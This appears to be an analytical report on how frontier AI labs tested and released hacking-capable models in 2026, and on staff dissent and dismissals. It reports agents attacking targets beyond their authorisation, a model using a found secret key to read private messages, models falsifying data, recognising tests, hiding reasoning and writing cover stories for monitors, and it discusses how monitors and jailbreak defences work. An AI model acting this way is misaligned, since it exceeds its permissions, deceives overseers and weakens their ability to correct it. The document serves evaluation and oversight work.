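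They suggested that the limit might be based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and misses much of what a model gains by reasoning step by step. This is a serious weakness because each lab would need to know that its rivals were keeping to the shared limit.

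## How the strongest models were tested and released in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all built models so good at hacking that the companies restricted full access to them. They also published far more about how they tested some of these models than Google and OpenAI had published about their testing in early 2025.

### Selected users first

In April, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous to release broadly. The model had found thousands of zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's makers, across every major operating system and web browser. According to Glitchwire, Anthropic gave the model to roughly 50 organisations through Project Glasswing and committed up to $100 million in usage credits. About a month later, OpenAI began giving GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model tuned for security work, to vetted teams that defend critical infrastructure.

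Attackers and defenders look for the same software flaws, so giving defenders a head start lets them fix some first. How much this helps depends on how long the head start lasts. OpenAI began selling GPT-6 Astra, its strongest hacking model at the time, to ordinary subscribers in September, about five months after Mythos Preview appeared. Astra came with safeguards, but five months is still not long for a hospital that runs old software and is slow to install patches.

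OpenAI also released Astra in stages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced access for a limited set of organisations on 3 September, and for all paying ChatGPT subscribers and API customers over the following days. OpenAI kept the most advanced hacking functions for a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. Like Anthropic with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, OpenAI sold the model widely but restricted its most dangerous capabilities.

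Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) said the model was for coding, office work and cyber defence and was "rolling out soon". The next day, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that the first users were selected defenders in Google's Fairwind Program, who got the model without its usual guardrails.

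Google DeepMind's model card for Argon is dated 13 October, the same day that *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) set out the company's approach to the model's safety. That is the date of the card's latest update, so Google may have posted an earlier version. If it didn't, the first users had Argon for almost two weeks before the public could read about its risks.

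That gap is shorter than the 22 days for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It is also easier to defend, because Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to all its free users within days, and a few vetted security teams can do much less damage than the general public. But these teams were using the version with the fewest protections, so they had more reason than most to want the test results. Google may have briefed them privately.

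On 28 October Google announced another model, Gemini 4 Carbon. In *Gemini 4 Carbon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) called it "our strongest model" and said it had state-of-the-art hacking skills. Google DeepMind's index of model cards still had no entry for Carbon on 23 November, though Google could have published its assessment somewhere else.

### What Google assessed in Argon

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long. It first covers misuse, with chapters on weapons, hacking and manipulation, then tests of the safeguards, then loss of control and alignment. Each misuse chapter sets out threat models, compares Argon with Google's critical capability levels, and has a separate part on independent external testing. Google's April 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't mention outside testers.

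Threat models determine what a lab tests, and they depend heavily on judgement. For Gemini 3 Pro in 2025, Google DeepMind looked for scenarios in which the model could plausibly give someone enough help to cause severe harm. It drew on published research, case studies, surveys of experts and its own staff's views. It called its estimates of harm "highly uncertain" because there is little historical data, but thought even rough estimates could show which scenarios mattered most.

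Google assessed Argon against version 3.1 of its framework, published on 17 April 2026. That version added "tracked capability levels" in some areas, as Google DeepMind (2025) noted in an update to an earlier post. Google assessed Argon against both the tracked and critical levels for weapons and loss of control, but only against the critical levels for hacking and manipulation.

The comparison with the critical level takes up about eleven pages for manipulation, five for weapons and two for hacking. Page counts are a crude measure, but they show that Google put real effort into assessing manipulation, which OpenAI had dropped from its framework in 2025.

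Google tested Argon's safeguards in two ways. Coverage evaluations check which dangerous requests the safeguards catch, and robustness tests check how well they withstand deliberate attempts to break them. A filter can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, it might catch every plainly worded request for help with a weapon but miss the same request when it is disguised.

Google found that Argon produced "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, and that humans remained involved even though AI was automating some parts of the work. The first finding depends on what counts as significant, and an end-to-end measure can stay flat for some time while one task after another is automated, because the tasks that still need people limit the overall pace. OpenAI similarly judged that Astra was below its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

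Google also assessed the overall risk of losing control of Argon and listed the key assumptions behind its conclusion, so critics can challenge an assumption without repeating any tests. The alignment assessment covers cheating, overreach and specification gaming, in which a model meets the literal terms of a task but defeats its purpose.

### What "cannot rule out" means

Labs often can't tell whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, because a low score may only reflect weak testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes its evaluations as "a lower bound on potential capabilities". A careful lab therefore treats an unclear result as if the model had crossed the threshold, and adds the safeguards that threshold requires.

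OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, disclosed that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit zero-days in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security rules, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including training and tests. By 1 September it had gathered enough evidence to say that Astra met the threshold.

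OpenAI's biology rating for Astra remained precautionary. It treated the model as High, the level that concerns help for novices, and used four tests of practical laboratory knowledge with thresholds based on human experts' performance.

| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols (108 questions) | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
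| Tacit knowledge (60 questions) | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols (156 questions) | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts a refusal as a correct answer because a model that refuses may know the answer, and someone may later extract it with a jailbreak. Counted this way, Astra passed three of the four thresholds, compared with two on the raw scores. The difference comes from the tacit knowledge test, where Astra answered about 38 of the 60 questions correctly and refused or deflected about 16. If those 16 are left out, it scored about 86%, which is also above the threshold, so OpenAI's conclusion doesn't depend on its very cautious way of counting.

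OpenAI thinks two of the three tests that Astra passed are close to saturated, meaning models do so well on them that a higher score provides little information. Anthropic had reached much the same view of its own quick biology tests in February. OpenAI also noted that laboratory trials with people might eventually change the High rating.

A model reaches the Critical level in biology if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or do the whole job without people. OpenAI ran four tests of biological prediction for this level, mostly with unpublished laboratory data. Where it had trained Astra to refuse, it tested a version trained to help with everything. Astra scored below the threshold on all four tests. But OpenAI called the thresholds preliminary and based three of them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts, so a different panel might have led to different thresholds.

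OpenAI retired two older tests and explained why. In one, some earlier versions of the model had used the name of a setting on the test computer to work out a fact the test was supposed to hide, a problem that readers could not have learned about from a score. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, went further and separated the evaluations the company uses to decide each rating from "additional informational assessments". This partly addresses a 2025 complaint by Reed and colleagues that readers couldn't tell which results would have changed a lab's decision.

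### The evidence behind the Critical rating

On most hacking tests Astra was far ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, which OpenAI had rated High.

| Test | Who ran it | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working out how 262 programs function without their source code (four tries) | OpenAI | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Breaking software like that used in OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
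| Attacking real software and hardware | Irregular | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Completing long attacks at least once | Irregular | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Astra also got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known browser flaws into working attacks. OpenAI discounted this result because Astra's training data probably included some of the flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then used a different one from its training data. OpenAI built a new version of the test from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than Sol on this version, and it found two unreported flaws.

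OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system in a laboratory. They supervised for safety but gave it no ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that this copy lacked some of the protections in the official release. They told Astra to try again on that release, and it succeeded in another 12 hours. It broke into the operating system in less than 12 hours.

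Irregular, the outside security company, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of its seven hardest challenges. Irregular's results alone would not clearly have put Astra at Critical, because both parts of the definition require success against well-protected systems. OpenAI's own evidence on the first part covers mainly one browser and one operating system, which falls short of the "many" systems that part requires.

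Still, OpenAI was probably right to choose the higher rating. If that rating was too high, some customers put up with safeguards they didn't need, but one that was too low could have left a very capable hacking tool poorly protected. A company may also gain some publicity by calling its product dangerous, which was a complaint about GPT-2, but this rating delayed OpenAI's training by weeks.

### From the rating to the release

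OpenAI's framework allows the release of a model rated Critical if the company judges that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. On 1 September OpenAI decided that Astra's safeguards met this standard. It released the model two days later, 27 days after its first warning, and published the system card the same day.

OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. This probably overstates Astra's advantage because, according to the system card, OpenAI had built its fixed set of jailbreaks to beat earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly. To check that Astra hadn't just learned to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an automated attacker it had not used in training.

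Astra also resisted 99.79% of the prompt-injection attacks in one internal test, up from 96.23% for Sol. Roughly one attack in 480 still worked. If attempts were independent, someone who made 500 would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9979^500). OpenAI has other safeguards, including software that looks for signs of misuse across conversations, so an attacker who gets past the model may still fail.

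OpenAI also warned that its monitors would sometimes pause or stop customers' legitimate work, even work with no obvious connection to security. In ChatGPT, the user may be asked to review the action before continuing, but in the API the task stops.

Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card's alignment section to add that the lack of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings" and to clarify which tests it had built after training the model. Later that month it corrected some figures on health questions. OpenAI had made a simpler claim in the launch announcement. It reported that in a test based on the Hugging Face break-in, Sol had gone beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra had done so in "0% of cases".

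### An outside test that complicates a zero

The break-in had happened while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills. OpenAI's new test gave a model a very hard or impossible hacking task and left a tempting but forbidden target within reach. Astra never tried to attack that target.

Before the release, the UK AI Security Institute ran a related test, putting Astra in simulated hacking challenges where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the instructions more explicitly ruled out using it, Astra did so in 2 of 500. Other AI models simulated the outside world, so nobody was harmed.

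The two results are compatible, since the scenarios differed, but anyone who knew only OpenAI's would have thought too highly of Astra. Clearer instructions may be a practical remedy, since they removed nearly all of the bad behaviour in the institute's tests. But some risk remains, and people who set up long tasks for an agent often forget to write down what it mustn't do.

OpenAI included the institute's findings in its card, along with some from Apollo Research that were harder to interpret. Apollo tested a near-final version of Astra for deception and sabotage. In one simulated research job, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Apollo had only three days for testing, with full access for two of them, and it found that Astra often recognised the tests. It concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in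 either direction.

SecureBio's findings mostly agreed with OpenAI's. Astra got the highest scores SecureBio had yet recorded on two versions of a virology test, but did about as well as Sol or somewhat worse on two other biology tests. This fits OpenAI's decision to keep the biology rating at High, though it raised the rating for hacking.

### The UK institute's December test

In April the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder networks with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, called Zero Energy, imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security, and the institute planted no way in. Experts took five months to build it, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks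 the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*.

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models broke into the network without human help in every completed run (12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra). GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing power. The institute had expected the network to hold for some time, and Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the speed of progress surprised it.

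The model succeeded in all twelve attempts, but it may not always succeed. A model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a 5% chance of such a streak, so the rate on this network is probably above 78%, which is high enough to worry about.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three conditions that limit what the result means for real companies. The institute switched off the model's hacking safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model extra access. A real security team might notice an intruder within five hours. The setup error is a bigger problem, because these runs don't show how often the model would have got in without it.

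Even so, the test supports OpenAI's Critical rating. OpenAI's browser and operating system tests mostly concerned the first part of the definition, finding and exploiting new flaws. Zero Energy concerns the second part, carrying out a whole attack from a broad goal, and comes from a body that doesn't sell the model. It also makes the failures on hardened targets in Irregular's tests look less reassuring than they did in September.

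It is much weaker evidence about whether OpenAI should have released the model. The rating is based on what Astra can do with its safeguards off. The release decision depends on how well those safeguards work, which someone would have to check by attacking them directly.

Outside tests can raise a lab's rating more easily than they can lower it. OpenAI would have had to explain how its own tests missed the ability if the institute had broken into a network with a model that OpenAI considered harmless, but if the institute had failed with Astra, OpenAI could fairly have replied that the testers hadn't got the best out of the model. The institute published this result three months after Astra's release and two weeks after OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2, so customers couldn't consider it before either launch. It can still influence how companies protect their own networks. The National Cyber Security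 Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

So far the institute has reported Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, possibly just because it tested them first. It expects to test other labs' models too, but for now Astra's results can't show whether OpenAI's model is more dangerous than Google's or Anthropic's.

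### Models that recognise tests

Researchers usually measure evaluation awareness by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. Apollo found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1% of Astra's runs at one reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At Astra's highest setting, the figure was 50.6%.

OpenAI tried to avoid the problem by making its tests more like ordinary work. It took 54,218 real tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its programming agent, and had Astra and Sol redo the last step with simulated tools. A monitor then checked for behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. It flagged 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%). In one flagged run, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra found a secret key and used it to read workplace messages without permission.

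To test the simulation's realism, OpenAI showed a judge model each original run beside its simulated version and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated run as real 42.6% of the time, fairly close to the 50% expected from guessing. But Astra still showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of the simulated runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and under 1% in the original traffic. On tasks where neither model voiced a suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so its better record doesn't come only from the cases where it visibly suspected a test.

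A model can also suspect a test without writing the suspicion down. The UK institute found that Astra, without writing any reasoning, can solve maths problems that take people about 31 minutes, up from less than 4 minutes for Sol. Some of that gain may come from Astra having seen the problems in training. But if a model can do more reasoning without writing it down, figures based on its written reasoning are best read as minimums for how often it suspects a test.

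Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In the institute's simulated attacks, Astra often considered whether its environment was fake, and it sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it has correctly recognized a simulation, the 12% figure exaggerates the danger. However, the institute pointed out that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their permitted limits. A model that treats everything as a test could do real damage. The institute was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI published the card.

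Google's weapons assessment of Argon covered evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. A model that hides an ability could be rated less dangerous than it is. OpenAI found that Astra could underperform without detection when told to, but did not find that it does so on its own.

### Use inside the lab

Outside testers usually see a model late in its development, after the lab's own staff and automated systems have been using it for some time. OpenAI finished external testing of GPT-5.5 only after broad internal use. On 7 August, it was still promising to work with government agencies and safety organisations on testing Astra, but it had already begun internal work with the model.

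The Hugging Face break-in showed why the period before release matters, because it involved an unreleased model that OpenAI was still testing. A rule requiring outside approval before any internal use would not have helped much, since a lab has to run a model to train it and find out what it can do. It makes more sense to ask for outside checks before a lab gives hundreds of employees an agent that can change the lab's code and reach its data.

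OpenAI now has a check before broad internal use. Astra had to pass alignment tests that could block its use, and then go through a period of restricted deployment, before it became broadly available to staff as a programming agent. OpenAI also encrypted copies of the model and set up monitors that page a person who can stop the work. These are improvements, and the company has since also given internal deployment its own section in the GPT-6.2 card. But OpenAI runs the tests and decides whether the model has passed, and its account of the Astra process describes no role for outsiders in that decision.

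During those weeks, therefore, only OpenAI monitors the model, partly by reading its chain of thought. Astra's chain of thought reveals less about misbehaviour than Sol's did, and Astra has more control over what it writes there. OpenAI has not seen Astra hide complex reasoning inside innocent text, and it thinks a monitor that sees only actions would catch many kinds of highly destructive behaviour. Subtler misconduct is harder to tell from an honest mistake. If the reasoning of the next generations of models becomes harder to monitor in the same way, OpenAI expects to have "significantly reduced confidence" that its current monitors can detect many forms of misconduct.

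## Public criticism and dissent at the labs in 2026

While a new model runs only inside a lab, almost no one but the lab's staff can notice that something is wrong. Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that testing needed to be quick to keep to the release schedule. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes an October letter to Altman in which 20 House Democrats repeated this account, citing The New York Times.

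OpenAI has since replayed the incident with new monitors, which flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. The company knew by then what to look for, so the figure probably overstates how well the monitors work. But the result does suggest that the two employees were at least partly right.

Warning the company internally is the least risky way for an employee to criticize it, but also the easiest for the company to ignore. Going public gets more attention, but the critic may lose a job or the trust of colleagues. Outside evaluators have a different problem, because they need the lab's permission to do their work. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that METR declined to comment on three dismissals at OpenAI in October, though one of the three people had been METR's technical contact at the company. METR may have declined only because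 it owed OpenAI confidentiality.

### Resignations in February and September

Employees who have decided to leave risk less by criticizing their lab. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led a team researching safeguards at Anthropic, resigned with an open letter warning that "the world is in peril". He wrote about how hard it is to let values govern actions, but he didn't accuse Anthropic of breaking any particular promise. The same week Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in The New York Times that she had resigned over the company's decision to test advertisements in ChatGPT. She feared that OpenAI would be tempted to exploit what people had told the chatbot in private. Hitzig's complaint was more useful for holding a lab to account, because outsiders can check later whether she was right.

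Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September had more visible effects. He had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Announcing his departure on 7 September, he wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that he thought OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

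Two people still at Anthropic then backed him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who had criticised xAI over Grok 4 the year before, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said companies kept building anyway because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

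When Marks faulted a rival in 2025, readers could suspect him of helping his employer, but in 2026 he criticized his employer too. Hubinger seems to have kept his job after speaking out, since The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026) still described him as Anthropic's head of alignment science in late November. The article also mentions Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher who said publicly in September that models were getting better at detecting when people were watching them.

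Amodei published his essay calling for a slowdown soon after Hubinger's post. On 12 September, five days after Coxon's announcement, Altman said that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. Coxon can't take all the credit, because the Hugging Face break-in had already alarmed the industry, and the July open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", had more than 1,300 signatures from lab employees by Nolan's count. Signing such a letter is much safer than resigning alone, since no company would want to dismiss several hundred researchers at once.

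### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around 1 October OpenAI dismissed three safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine internal records for that investigation. Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases and coined the term "pacing" for a deliberate slowdown.

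The trouble apparently began with a leak, when The Information published an article on 1 September about a technique in Astra that reportedly improved the model's performance but made its reasoning less visible to people. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI's security team called the three researchers into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. Constantin reports that OpenAI found disappearing messages switched on in the chats with Greenblatt.

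On 8 October Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny leaking to The Information and say they don't know who did. They argue that they had no motive, because the article undermined their efforts to get several companies to limit models whose reasoning people can't monitor. The table combines the letter with their individual posts on X.

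| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing its policies for the investigation |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, with a hint that he had leaked company secrets | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing material |
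| Wang | Access to an executive's email | OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting, and she had asked IT to remove it |

Wang also admits that she opened a sensitive email by accident. According to the letter, she told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI gave a different account, saying at first that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). On 9 October it called the dismissals a response to a "breach of trust" and said they "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It added that it couldn't do its work "without a high degree of trust" (Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). An unnamed research leader wrote in an internal memo, which OpenAI gave to NPR, that "we do not terminate employees for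 raising concerns".

The two sides disagree most sharply about METR. Korbak says the only reason OpenAI gave him, orally, was the way he dealt with METR, and that nobody told him what he had said or when. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR when it spoke to Forlini. But NPR paraphrased the company as saying that the mishandling of information "went beyond" the work with an outside evaluator, which suggests that this work was at least part of the complaint. OpenAI also said that all three had broken its rules more than once.

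OpenAI had a legitimate interest in protecting its model designs, since a company that thinks its models are dangerous should worry about who learns how to build them. Disappearing messages leave no record of whether an employee followed the rules. An employer may also have good legal reasons not to publish its evidence against former staff. If OpenAI had clear proof that the three passed on model designs, many people who care about safety would probably support the dismissals.

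OpenAI has not published such proof, however, and the three say it hasn't shown them any either. Balesni invited OpenAI to write to him with specific concerns and predicted that it wouldn't, because he thought the stated reasons were a pretext. Greenblatt's employer was one of the two organisations that OpenAI had invited in, so messages to someone there could have been a leak, ordinary work on the investigation, or a mix of the two.

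The public evidence doesn't settle who is right, but that matters less to other staff than knowing what conduct is allowed. Korbak and colleagues wrote that if normal conduct last month can get someone dismissed this month, everyone at OpenAI has to guess. They asked the company to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They also asked it to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators and to avoid changes that make models harder to monitor. OpenAI's memo "strongly" agreed with these recommendations, so the two sides did not disagree about the stated policy.

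The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. OpenAI said it was still committed to outside evaluators, and on 22 October METR published a critical report on how the company monitored its own AI agents. A week later, the House Democrats wrote to Altman, asking him to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information and to answer 11 sets of questions by 13 November. They called the three "apparent whistleblowers", an awkward label because the three say they never gave outsiders any confidential information.

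### Gag clauses and whistleblowing policies

Critics had already forced OpenAI to change one rule in 2024. Some of its employment agreements contained non-disparagement terms, which forbade people to criticise the company, and others let it cancel vested equity, the shares an employee had already earned. A researcher who left could therefore lose a lot of money by speaking out.

In the summer of 2024, anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Whistleblowers Blog's *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* describes a letter in which five senators, led by Brian Schatz, asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about agreements that might stop staff from reporting risks to regulators. Altman soon announced on X that OpenAI had removed such terms, according to CapEdge. Employees had also warned that the company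 had rushed the safety testing of its latest model.

This is one of the clearer cases of criticism changing a lab's conduct. The demand was specific, it came with the threat of a regulator getting involved, and OpenAI gave up little by meeting it. Coxon probably could not have written so freely about OpenAI if the old terms had still bound him. But the public can't tell how many other former employees keep quiet because of a contract they signed.

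Whistleblowers have also corrected the public record. Two Democrats in Congress, Warren and Trahan, wrote to Altman in 2024 that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022, before OpenAI's safety board had approved it. Microsoft at first denied this, then confirmed it after a former OpenAI employee spoke out.

A whistleblowing policy is supposed to make such disclosures less risky by stating what employees can disclose, whom they can tell, and how the company will protect them. Only two of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index had published theirs. A company with an unpublished policy may treat its staff well, but outsiders can't check whether it kept its promises in a particular case.

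Just publishing these policies wouldn't have helped much in October, because they protect people who raise concerns and OpenAI says it dismissed the three researchers for something else. In a similar case in April 2024, OpenAI dismissed another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

Safety researchers are unusually exposed to this kind of accusation because they often have to discuss unreleased models with outsiders. OpenAI would protect them better with a written rule on what they may share, and written reasons when it dismisses someone for breaking it, than with a general promise not to retaliate. The company would benefit too, because it could cite the rule when it dismisses someone.

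### Staff who doubt the newest models

Lab employees kept talking to outsiders after the dismissals, though many did so anonymously. On 24 November Axios, citing more than two dozen people familiar with the debates at Anthropic and OpenAI, reported that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others thought the companies should stop training new models.

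These sources gave technical reasons for their fear. Reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for passing tests, makes models more capable but also better at cheating to get the reward. The most advanced internal models had also sometimes hidden their reasoning, or written what the sources called a "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. This goes further than OpenAI's published findings from September, which said it had not seen Astra hide complex reasoning inside innocent text. Both accounts may be accurate, since the sources' later account concerns models that neither company has released.

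Several employees told Axios that executives had lost touch with the severity of the risks, and some feared they would choose profits over safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". Six days later, Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying its next model.

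The number of worried employees is unknown, because "many" could mean thirty people or a thousand. Frightened people may also be more willing to talk to a reporter. But the fears match what Hubinger and Marks had written under their own names.

Some of the insiders wanted the companies to keep their strongest models internal and sell products built with them, but not access to the models. This would keep a dangerous model away from most attackers. It would also weaken reporting norms, which mostly apply when a lab releases a model. A lab that never released its best model might never have to publish a system card for it. Anthropic's policy partly closes this gap by requiring a Risk Report on internal models that pose significant extra risk.

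### Zarkesh's letter to Anthropic

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on training models to use computers, and later led a research infrastructure team. He left about three months before publishing his criticism. Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, credits Anthropic for its safety research, its work on regulation and its costly decisions, including the delay. He also believes its founders were sincere, but argues that this sincerity has led the company astray.

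The argument starts from a belief most people at Anthropic share, that their company is more likely than its competitors to do good. If so, there is "a strong altruistic case for keeping Anthropic ahead", and it becomes easier to give up a safety principle that would slow the company down. Zarkesh thinks this explains how Anthropic's strategy changed. The company was first unsure whether to research making models more capable at all, then wanted to stay near the frontier without advancing it, and now thinks it desirable to work towards AI that improves itself. He also cites the withdrawn pledge to pause.

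Anthropic justifies its own speed partly by saying that others can't be trusted to lead. That justification weakens if it comes to think better of OpenAI. Zarkesh worries that this gives the company and each of its employees an incentive to keep thinking badly of competitors. He says he didn't see how much this had affected his own thinking until he left and had hundreds of conversations with people elsewhere.

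The invented example of two labs in the discussion of competitor clauses shows why such a bias would do harm. If the penalty is the one used there and the public excuses a lab whose rival also released early, a lab does better by waiting only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to wait. If the true probability is 80%, waiting is worth 2.6 on average and releasing is worth 2.4. But a lab that underestimates its rival and puts the probability at 50% will expect 2 from waiting and 2.25 from releasing, so it will release. Its rival will then have good reason to trust it less next time.

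Zarkesh's main evidence of better intentions at OpenAI is its decision to publish figures for its models' perplexity, the measure its leaders have suggested as a basis for limiting AI. Faisal's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* (2026) dates this to 22 November. Labs guard such figures closely, and OpenAI published them without any assurance that its rivals would do the same. Zarkesh called it "a true olive branch". According to IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), he was unhappy that Amodei's essay gave the disclosure a single sentence. He wants Amodei and Altman to spend more time talking to each other.

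He concedes to sceptics that OpenAI may think limits based on perplexity would suit its competitive position, and that the measure is only a rough guide to how much harm a model can do. He also accepts that Anthropic has historical reasons to distrust OpenAI, though he now considers his earlier view of Altman "far too cynical", as EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) reports. Faisal, citing Business Insider, notes that Anthropic declined to comment on the letter.

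Zarkesh's account of the incentive is convincing, and Coxon and Marks had each described it in September, writing that fear of less responsible rivals keeps the labs building. But a belief can be true even when people have an incentive to hold it. Less than two months before Zarkesh wrote, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers and given the public only general reasons, without evidence. Its executives had also disregarded a warning about monitoring before the break-in. Given that record, an honest observer could decide not to rely on OpenAI's good faith.

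Labs may also need to trust each other less than Zarkesh thinks. Outside evaluators with real access could check whether a rival is keeping an agreement, so the labs would need to trust only the evaluators. Zarkesh replies that judgement calls will remain, and that each lab must believe the other is trying to keep to the spirit of the deal. This seems right for an agreement to slow down, because so much happens inside the company, but it applies much less to publishing a system card on time, which anyone can check.

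### Does criticism between rivals enforce standards?

Researchers at other labs are well-informed critics. They know what a test requires, what a competent team could have done in the time, and where the wording of a system card is evasive. Many have also worked for the company they criticise or for its competitors. Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, and Korbak worked at Anthropic before he joined OpenAI. Some of their criticism raises technical questions that few outsiders would think to ask. For example, EconoTimes reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft has said Anthropic's welfare training could make Claude harder to control. Researchers could settle this by comparing how models with and without such training respond to attempts to correct them or shut them down.

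Sceptics reply that labs choose their targets to suit themselves. Anthropic has built its brand on safety, so it gains whenever customers think its rivals are careless. When it restricted Fable 5 in June, the developers it didn't want to help were also its competitors. SpaceXAI likewise used its card for Grok 4.5 to advertise that it never silently downgraded its models.

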